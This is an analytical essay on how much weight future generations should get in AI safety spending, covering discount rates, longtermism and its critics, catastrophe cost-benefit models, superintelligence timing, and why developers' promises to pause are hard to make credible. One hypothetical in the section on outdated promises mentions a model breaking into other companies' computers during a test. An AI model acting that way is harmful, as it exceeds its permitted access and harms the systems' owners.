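In *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, Reglitz argues that the living owe future people more than a minimum, and that shaping the world those people will live in strengthens the case. Frontier developers shape that world more than most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catriona McKinnon argues that creating or speeding up a possible cause of extinction undermines human security even if extinction never follows. If she is right, a developer can't excuse a reckless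 release by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

Developers must watch for harm from their systems even if, as they sometimes argue, a less careful rival would build the same systems anyway. They may be right, and one company's withdrawal may achieve little, but a driver in a street race still has to watch for pedestrians even if the race would go on without him. A developer that claims its participation makes AI development safer should also be able to show how. The duty to look for harm remains if AI brings later people great benefits, such as new medicines, just as a drug company must look for the side effects of a product that saves thousands of lives.

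Investors, customers and governments that subsidise the industry share responsibility with developers, because they also help to create the risk and share in the gains. The United States, home to several leading developers, owes more than a state with no AI industry because it benefits from them and can regulate them directly. A poor state without such an industry has done little to create the danger and has other urgent needs to fund. It might owe only what a bystander owes, such as reporting serious incidents and refusing to shelter companies trying to escape regulation elsewhere.

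A developer's duty should last as long as the risk the developer created, which may outlast the company. Pontin describes British aristocratic families who held coalfields on trust for their heirs. They leased the land to mining companies for short periods, limited how much coal the companies could extract, and required them to restore the landscape afterwards. The heirs had no part in the bargain, but a living owner could refuse the companies access to the coal unless they accepted those terms.

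## How much weight the future should get in today's budgets

Anyone who pays for AI safety research or monitoring has to decide how much a later benefit is worth today. The British families who leased out their coalfields made a similar exchange, giving up some rent for a restored landscape decades later. Governments weigh later benefits and costs using a social discount rate, the percentage by which their value falls for each year of delay.

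Over long periods, small differences in the discount rate have huge effects. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years is valued today at about $137 billion at a rate of 1%, $2.7 billion at 3% and $58 million at 5%. A government using 5% should therefore refuse to spend $60 million now to prevent that loss.

### Growth, impatience and extinction

Economists usually derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928:

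r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term η (eta) measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The term δ (delta) is the rate at which well-being itself counts for less the later it comes.

The product ηg reflects differences in wealth. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in 2126 will be about seven times as rich as people today, so an extra dollar will do them less good. This is a sensible reason to discount money but a poor reason to discount lives, since a missed allergy can kill a rich patient as easily as a poor one. Discounting for wealth also depends on continued growth. If a disaster left later people poorer than people today, g would be negative, and an extra dollar would do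 more good then than now.

Economists have used δ to account for both pure impatience and the risk of extinction. Ramsey called pure impatience "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But even a perfectly patient planner should discount future benefits a little, because humanity might die out before they arrive. Nicholas Stern, who led the UK government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his overall discount rate was 1.4%.

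William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought this much too low. He set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 5.5% if growth is 2%. He wanted the rate to match the returns people actually earn on investments. If a government puts money into a project that returns 1.4% when it could have earned 5.5% elsewhere, it leaves later people poorer than they might have been. But the higher return helps them only if someone makes the better investment and keeps the proceeds for the people who will suffer the harm, and no investment can compensate people who have been killed.

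Nordhaus's δ, applied to lives, also implies that one death today matters as much as about 20 deaths in 200 years. Someone who prefers a modest holiday this year to a better one next year is impatient only about his own pleasures, but a minister who counts 20 later deaths as one imposes that impatience on other people. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure impatience. Economists are more divided. In a survey the paper cites, 38% of specialists in discounting agreed with the philosophers.

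Uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use lower rates for later years. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the trillion-dollar loss is worth either $137 billion or $58 million today, which averages about $68 billion. A single rate of 1.35% gives the same answer. For a loss next year, the same averaging gives a rate of almost 3%. The equivalent rate falls toward 1% for later losses because the 5% rate contributes less and less to the average. The UK Treasury's guidance has long used declining rates, starting at 3.5% and falling in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

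### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, effects on the far future matter most. By the far future they mean everything after about a century. Their argument has five premises:

1. Well-being counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The value of an option is its expected value, meaning the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.
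3. The expected number of future people is vast.
4. People today can predictably change how the far future goes.
5. Some of these changes are so cheap that money spent on them does far more good than money spent on present needs.

The first premise is nearly indispensable. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure impatience would defeat the argument. They treat the second premise as a simplification and think a risk-averse planner would have even more reason to prevent catastrophes.

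To support the third, they calculate that if humanity stayed on Earth for another million years, with ten billion people living in each century, there would be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. Settling the Milky Way could allow 10^36, and conscious digital minds could raise the figure further. Even if such large populations are unlikely, they account for most of the average number of lives across possible futures, so the main estimate is 10^24, and the argument is also tested with 10^18 and 10^14.

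Greaves and MacAskill defend the fourth premise against the objection that most effects fade. They argue that some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is permanent, and a dictator who used superintelligent AI to crush all opposition might make his rule permanent too. Preventing such a dictatorship would improve the lives of people who were going to exist anyway, so even a reader who sees no loss in happy people never being born can accept this example.

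For the fifth premise, they compare long-term projects with malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. The money would then cut the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. The table gives the expected lives saved per $100 for each estimate of the future population.

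| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, which assumes neither space settlement nor digital minds, AI safety is the only option in the table that is more cost-effective than bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so this result has the weakest evidence of any in the table.

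Even if an option is best, people may not be obliged to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the stakes are high enough to create such a duty, but Mogensen disputes this in *Staking Our Future*. People ordinarily think they may keep some of their income even when a stranger could use it better, and it is unclear why they should lose that freedom because there are very many possible beneficiaries.

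### How large the future really is

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes their calculations.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, a little above what several longtermists estimate for this one. It can then expect to last four more centuries instead of 10,000, and the expected number of future lives falls from 10^14 to 40 billion. A programme that removed this century's risk entirely would add only one century to humanity's expected future, because every later century would still carry the 20% risk. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, concludes that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should value reducing its dangers.

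The same reasoning shrinks the figure for AI. Cutting this century's risk by 0.001 percentage point would save a billion expected lives if surviving this century guaranteed 10^14 future people. If the risk is instead 20% in every century, the same cut would save 500,000 expected lives, at $2,000 each. That is still twice as cost-effective as bed nets, but the inputs are guesses, so a twofold advantage means little.

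Some reductions in risk are also much larger than they sound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could last a billion years. Thorstad points out that this calculation concerns the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must stay below about two in a million. People alive today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little control over the ten million centuries after it.

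Thorstad corrected a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme against biological threats. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming that the total risk is 20% per century and that the programme reduces risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

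Future populations may also be small because people choose to have few children. If the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, as one projection assumes, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people, the AI safety spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider would save 300,000 lives per $1 billion, or about $3,300 per life, which is close to the price of saving a life with bed nets.

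Longtermists can reply that the risk may fall. If humanity becomes much safer after a dangerous period, surviving this century makes a very long future possible. Thorstad finds this "time of perils" hypothesis poorly supported, but the longtermists' reply doesn't require it to be likely. Someone who gives it a 1% chance, and thinks a safe humanity would last a million years at ten billion people per century, should expect about a trillion future lives, 25 times the 40 billion above.

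Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that if both estimates seem equally credible, the lower one dominates over long periods, just as the lower discount rate did. A similar reply applies to population, because even a small chance that birth rates recover would greatly raise the expected number of future people.

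### Tiny chances and unknown effects

These replies put a lot of weight on unlikely futures. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01% chance of settling the whole Milky Way adds at least 10^32 expected lives. With numbers this large, even a tiny probability gives a huge expected value. Suppose a stranger asks for money to save 10^45 people, with a one-in-10^30 chance of success. By expected value, paying him is better than saving a million people for certain. Most people would think something was wrong with the method. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case may depend on how we treat very small probabilities.

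Ignoring small probabilities altogether also has absurd results. It would allow a factory to expose 300 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, killing about 300 of them. The chances in AI policy are far larger than the stranger's. Under Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and governments regulate pollutants that pose smaller risks than that to any one person. The worry about tiny probabilities is most serious for estimates that rely on other galaxies, or for a donor whose $100 barely changes the odds.

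Greaves and MacAskill also consider what a longtermist would have done in the Middle Ages. Such a person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without knowing how much science would matter. A modern longtermist could be just as badly mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill answer that funding AI safety research is still more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

That seems right for research that finds faults, but less certain for research that makes a reckless launch more attractive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that actors who value only their own survival should accept larger gambles with AI than humanity should. A new safeguard might reduce the danger just enough to persuade such an actor to launch. Ignorance about the future is a stronger objection to detailed plans for the year 3000 than to preventing extinction, because later people must be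 alive to correct almost any mistake.

### Counting only people now alive

A government could avoid most of these disputes by counting only people alive today. Suppose a catastrophe could kill all 340 million people in the United States, and a programme cuts the chance of it by 0.1 percentage point. The programme saves 340,000 lives in expectation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, a figure they infer partly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. At that value, the programme is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per American.

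This example simplifies an argument by Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They use more cautious figures to assess a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count 330 million Americans and assume that a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, so the same 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk saves at least 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion. They put the cost below $400 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test.

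The weakest assumption is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This illustrates the claim but provides no evidence for it. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. But on their cautious figures, the programme would cost more than it was worth if the true cut were below about 0.06 points.

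The monetary value placed on a life could also be wrong. Economists estimate it from small risks to individual workers, and people might place quite a different value on protection from a disaster that would kill everyone they knew. The total also depends on the combined effect of several programmes, and each may leave less risk for the others to reduce. If either of two measures alone would halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

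Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance, with most of the rest going to defence against biological threats. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

They think governments should rely on this kind of analysis because voters would not accept the sacrifices that longtermism requires. A government that cared overwhelmingly about future generations might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies for a tiny gain in safety, and it would soon lose an election.

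Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, studies AI alone. In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is roughly the size of the risk, times the value of remaining life, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If the risk is 1%, remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and 1% more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of 1%, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 180 × 0.01 = 0.018).

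In the main case of his full model, recommended spending is higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk over that decade from 1% to 0.67%. This case gives future people no weight. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Changing one other assumption at a time, while still giving future people no weight, puts recommended spending between 5.9% and 23.2% of GDP a year.

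Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was at least 1% in about 65% of them. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). But in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the money did too little to reduce it.

Nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk. Jones treated every level of effectiveness from useless to almost perfect as equally likely, and a different range would have produced a different average. The field also has too few experienced researchers to use $310 billion well next year. His results support a large increase more strongly than they support any particular sum, especially since the US testing centre's ceiling is $10 million.

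### What waiting costs the living

Caution can also lead to deaths if it delays an AI system that could cure diseases. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

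Waiting may also make a launch safer, and Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

This simple model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses a one-in-40 chance of dying each year for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about one person in 130 each year. At that death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because death rates rise as the people now alive grow older.

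In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers could learn the most during that pause because they would have the actual system to study. He notes that the old, sick and poor have more reason than others to want an early launch. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

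Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A patient can consent to dangerous surgery for himself, but no company or government has everyone's consent to gamble with their lives. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that a view limited to existing people might be part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to study separately. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion and leaves future generations for later work.

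His argument is mainly against long pauses. If every year of waiting leads to more deaths, then research that makes AI safe sooner and monitoring that shows when a system is safe enough to use both become more valuable.

### What future people add

The interests of people alive today already justify much more spending than governments now provide, if the estimates of risk are even roughly right. Counting future people justifies spending even more. When Jones gave weight to future people equal in number to those now alive, his main recommendation rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The average across his simulations rose from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which the recommended spending was zero fell from 33% to 15%.

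Future people make a bigger difference to decisions about delaying superintelligence. Suppose it would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that now occur each year. If we count lives, and only those of the eight billion people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If 30 billion future people count equally, a cut of 0.16 points is enough, and with a trillion, 0.006 points is enough. Launching sooner may therefore be better for people now alive even when delay would be better for humanity as a whole.

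Some projects do little for people alive today, such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. People may become willing to pay more if they think more about the future. In one survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

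If governments budgeted only for the interests of people alive today, they would neglect harms that take generations to appear. Ministers in 2027 would have almost no reason to pay for a search for a fault in hospital AI that would not kill anyone until 2200. To justify the spending, they would have to appeal to the interests of patients in 2200, or to what living people want for those patients.

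## Why long-term promises are hard to believe

Suppose ministers in 2027 decide to pay for that search and promise that it will run until 2200. Their promise is hard to believe partly because ministers lose elections and new ones have other priorities. Economists have identified another reason, which would apply even if the same well-meaning people stayed in charge forever.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. Suppose people build 500 houses anyway. A levee would now cost $50 million and prevent $80 million of damage, so a government that cares about its citizens will build it. The builders can work this out beforehand, so they ignore the announcement. The country ends up with houses in a bad place and a $50 million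 bill, even though building the levee was sensible once the houses were there.

A government's plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Patents have this problem. A government wants to promise inventors a monopoly so that they will develop new drugs. Once a drug exists, patients would be better off if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expect the government to allow copying won't develop the next one.

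Kydland and Prescott assumed that the planners in these examples consider the whole future each time they decide. The problem is that nothing makes later planners take account of how expectations of their decisions affect what people do today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that this problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

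### A developer at the threshold

A developer might promise to stop building more capable models if its tests reveal a danger it can't control. The promise would bring immediate benefits. Cautious hospitals would sign contracts, researchers who worry about AI would join the developer, and legislators would feel less need to act. By the time tests revealed such a danger, the developer would already have had many of these benefits, and stopping would let a rival take the lead.

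The table shows invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two developers, A and B, that have both made this promise. Each cell lists A's profit first, then B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B stops, A makes $8 billion by continuing and $6 billion by stopping. If B continues, A makes $3 billion by continuing and nothing by stopping. A therefore breaks its promise whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They make $3 billion each when they could have made $6 billion each by keeping their promises.

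In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI companies the same month in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

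A developer that cares about safety may still be tempted to keep going. If it thinks it is more careful than its rival, it may conclude that stopping would make disaster more likely.

Real developers also choose many times and can react to each other, which gives them more room to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a slowly rising level of safety. In one pattern it describes, the leader races to a chosen distance above that level, then pauses until safety or the other firm catches up. But even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

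### When breaking a promise doesn't pay

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), people commit themselves when they make backing out impossible or costly, and the commitment is credible when others believe they will follow through. If backing out is possible, a developer that cares only about money will keep its promise when

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

*p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and penalizes the developer for it, *L* is the loss the developer suffers as a result, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise. In the payoff table, A gains $3 billion by breaking its promise if B continues. The next table starts from that case and changes one number at a time.

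| Case | Chance of paying | Loss | Expected loss | Gain | Keeps the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | $8 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Breaches are harder to detect | 20% | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | No |
| The penalty is smaller | 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | No |
| The lead is worth more | 50% | $8 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | No |

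With the smaller penalty, A would still keep its promise if it trusted B to stop, because it would then gain only $2 billion by continuing. Whether a moderate penalty works can therefore depend on whether the developers trust each other.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to companies that handle personal data in India. In its example, obeying the law costs 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator punishes costs 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. Obeying is cheaper if the chance of punishment is above 2.9%, so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

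For frontier developers, the gain from breaking a promise could be far larger than an ordinary compliance cost, and it can grow quickly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If the gain from breaking a promise grew in proportion, a penalty that was just large enough to deter this in 2025 would now have to be about twelve times as large.

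Vague wording makes it harder to tell whether a promise has been broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the twelve companies it assessed lacked clear, binding commitments to halt development if their safeguards were insufficient. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". The word "may" allows xAI to leave the system on without breaking this promise.

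Threats of punishment can also be time-inconsistent. A government may threaten to close any developer that breaks a safety rule. But Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. If closing a developer would shrink pensions and disrupt hospitals, the developer may doubt the threat, just as the builders doubted the announcement about flood defences. A smaller penalty may deter more if the government is more likely to impose it. For example, a 60% chance of losing $6 billion is an expected loss of $3.6 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for a 5% chance of losing $50 billion.

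### Gaining by giving up choices

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having more options can leave a person worse off when others are deciding whether to trust them. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, by confessing to something shameful or doing something shameful in front of him, so that the kidnapper could safely let him go.

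A law against building on the flood plain would help in a similar way, because the government would never have to decide whether to build the levee. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* draws the general lesson from Kydland and Prescott that policymakers can sometimes get better results by limiting their own discretion.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a national leader to convince other states. One is to mobilise troops, which costs money up front, whatever happens next. The other is to make a public threat, which is hard to abandon because voters at home will punish a leader who backs down.

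A developer that spends $1 billion on a safety laboratory gives some evidence that it cares about safety, since a company that didn't care would be less likely to spend the money. But when the developer reaches the danger threshold, that money is gone whether it stops or not, and its gain from continuing may be unchanged. To commit itself, it could instead deposit $8 billion with a trustee who will give the money away if an external auditor finds a breach. If the developer keeps its word, it pays only the cost of locking up the money. For a promise meant to last decades, a penalty for breach is usually better than spending up front, because evidence about the present managers' character reveals little about their successors.

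*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. Besides costly signals, it discusses "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make such an attack difficult or impossible. A developer could do something similar by giving up the chips it would need to train a larger model.

Companies may also want a government to bind them to safety standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it. In some cases, minimum safety standards make the product safer and both companies better off, so they would have reason to ask for regulation. But a weak standard for the second company can make the product less safe than no regulation at all, because the first company then spends less on safety.

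Anthropic's position in 2026 roughly fits this analysis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, committed it to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, but left limits on the pace of development to agreements between companies and between governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share-offering prospectus the same way. Admitting evaluators makes breaches easier to detect and gives rivals little advantage, but slowing down without them would be much more expensive.

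### Elections, budgets and later parliaments

Governments change hands, so any later minister can cancel a twenty-year monitoring programme or leave it out of a yearly budget. The minister who starts the programme also has to find the money now, while later ministers will get most of the credit.

Formal rules protect long-term promises less than they seem to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that this oversight ended after a change of administration. A statute is harder to remove than an order, but a parliament can generally repeal what an earlier one enacted, and in Britain no parliament can bind its successors. Even without repeal, a law may have little force. In 2015 the British Parliament set a legal target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The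 government was able to cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the law, because it required ministers to do little more than explain a missed target to Parliament.

States face the same dilemma with one another as developers do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." No court could collect a penalty from the United States or China, so the consequences of breaking an agreement would depend on what other states were willing to do.

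Governments do sometimes invest for the long term. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that politicians accept costs now for later benefits when three conditions hold. They must feel reasonably sure that the costs won't lose them the next election, expect the later benefits to be large enough, and have the institutional power to overcome groups that don't want to pay.

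In the late 1990s, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the public pension plan from 5.6% of covered earnings to 9.9% over a few years, and to invest the surplus. Later governments cannot easily undo this, because major changes need the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, which must together have at least two-thirds of the population.

AI safety meets Jacobs's second condition less well than pensions did. Canadian workers could expect to collect their own pensions, and actuaries could estimate the benefits. Nobody can estimate with much confidence what an AI monitoring programme will prevent. The first condition is easier to meet at present, because few voters would notice $20 million a year for a testing centre. But programmes that voters don't notice are also easy to cut. If a government spent 1% of GDP on AI safety, it would have to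 defend the cost at every election.

### Promises that a supplier can enforce

Companies can make believable promises that last for decades. Nolan reported that Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion and showed payments running to 2045.

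Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November total came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, leaving about $682 billion without them. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion total in an earlier draft of the prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the draft said. By contrast, Anthropic could cancel most of its agreements with xAI at 90 days' notice.

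Google can believe Anthropic's promise to pay because it will know exactly how much it has received and can sue for the rest. Schelling observed that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable because without it nobody would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it. People born in 2200 can't sue Anthropic or withhold anything it needs, so they can't demand an enforceable promise as its suppliers could. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic cares more about chips than about safety.

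The enforceable promises may make the others harder to keep. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion in contract payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it could still sell its existing ones, but it would owe much of this money even if customers left for a rival. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so a pause of a few months would not necessarily ruin it. But a pause would cost the company more than it would have before it signed these contracts, so it would gain more by breaking a promise to stop.

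### When a promise ought to bend

An outdated promise can commit a company to the wrong action, which is worse than making it keep running a useless test. Suppose a developer irrevocably promised in 2023 to stop if a model passed a particular chemistry exam, because passing seemed at the time like a sign that the model could help make a weapon. By 2026, models that pass might be safe to use with good safeguards, and keeping the promise would hold back useful medical research. The promise also would not cover a model that broke into other companies' computers during a test, because nobody in 2023 had thought to include that.

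An unconditional promise to stop could also do harm if it left the lead to a careless rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make binding promises "dual-use". A state that can bind itself to keep a promise might, for instance, also bind itself to carry out a threat.

A promise can include some of this flexibility. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can be fixed, such as "no flood relief, period", or can specify different responses to different circumstances. A developer could promise to stop unless independent evaluators confirm that its safeguards work, or to stop if its main rivals verifiably stop too. But nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so some right to revise the promise is reasonable.

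The timing of the developer's revisions matters a great deal. If it replaces the chemistry exam two years before any of its models could pass, it doesn't yet know whether the change will help or hurt it, but if it does so the week after a model passes, it is probably escaping the promise. To guard against this, it could apply revisions only to models it has not begun to train, or require the consent of someone who does not profit from the change. The first safeguard would delay new rules, and the person whose consent is required under the second might be slow or wrong.

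### Four questions to ask of any promise

People can judge a long-term promise by asking who can release the promiser from it, who would detect a breach, what the promiser would lose by breaking it, and whether it would outlast the people who made it. The first question matters because a developer that can release itself may do so when it reaches the threshold at which it promised to stop, since stopping would then mean giving up a lot. The second and third help people estimate the expected loss from a breach, which must be at least as large as the gain for the promise to be believable. The fourth matters because successors may not share the values or the fear of embarrassment that kept the original promisers honest.

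In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. The table compares that statement with Anthropic's contract with Google.

| Question | Contract with Google | Statement that Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who can release Anthropic? | Google | Anthropic, by continuing to believe that it can build AI safely |
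| Who would detect a breach? | Google, when a payment fell short | Possibly staff or the outside evaluators, if the change of belief left a record |
| What would a breach cost? | The unpaid difference, and perhaps legal costs | Criticism, and perhaps the loss of some staff and customers |
| Does it outlast its authors? | Yes, it runs until July 2033 whoever is in charge | Only if later managers choose to honour it |

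Amodei may well mean what he wrote, and staff who joined Anthropic for its views on safety would make it harder for him to go back on his word. Someone who replaced him in 2030 could truthfully say they had never promised to stop, but they would still have to pay Google.

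## Voluntary pledges and how they have been kept

Since 2023, AI companies have been making promises to governments that no court can enforce. The most thorough study of whether they keep these promises covers eight commitments that the Biden White House secured. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed the following year. They agreed, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report what their models can and can't do.

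*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%).

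The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. The average score across that commitment's three indicators was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. This may partly be because the commitments suited their businesses better. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the White House asked for the same commitments from companies in very different businesses, some of which hardly develop models. A software firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to guard, so a zero for weight security matters less for it than for a frontier developer. But Meta, which trains its own large models, also scored zero for weight security.

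### What published evidence can miss

A score based on what companies publish can be too low. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it looks for spies among its staff. Some of the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights may have had good security.

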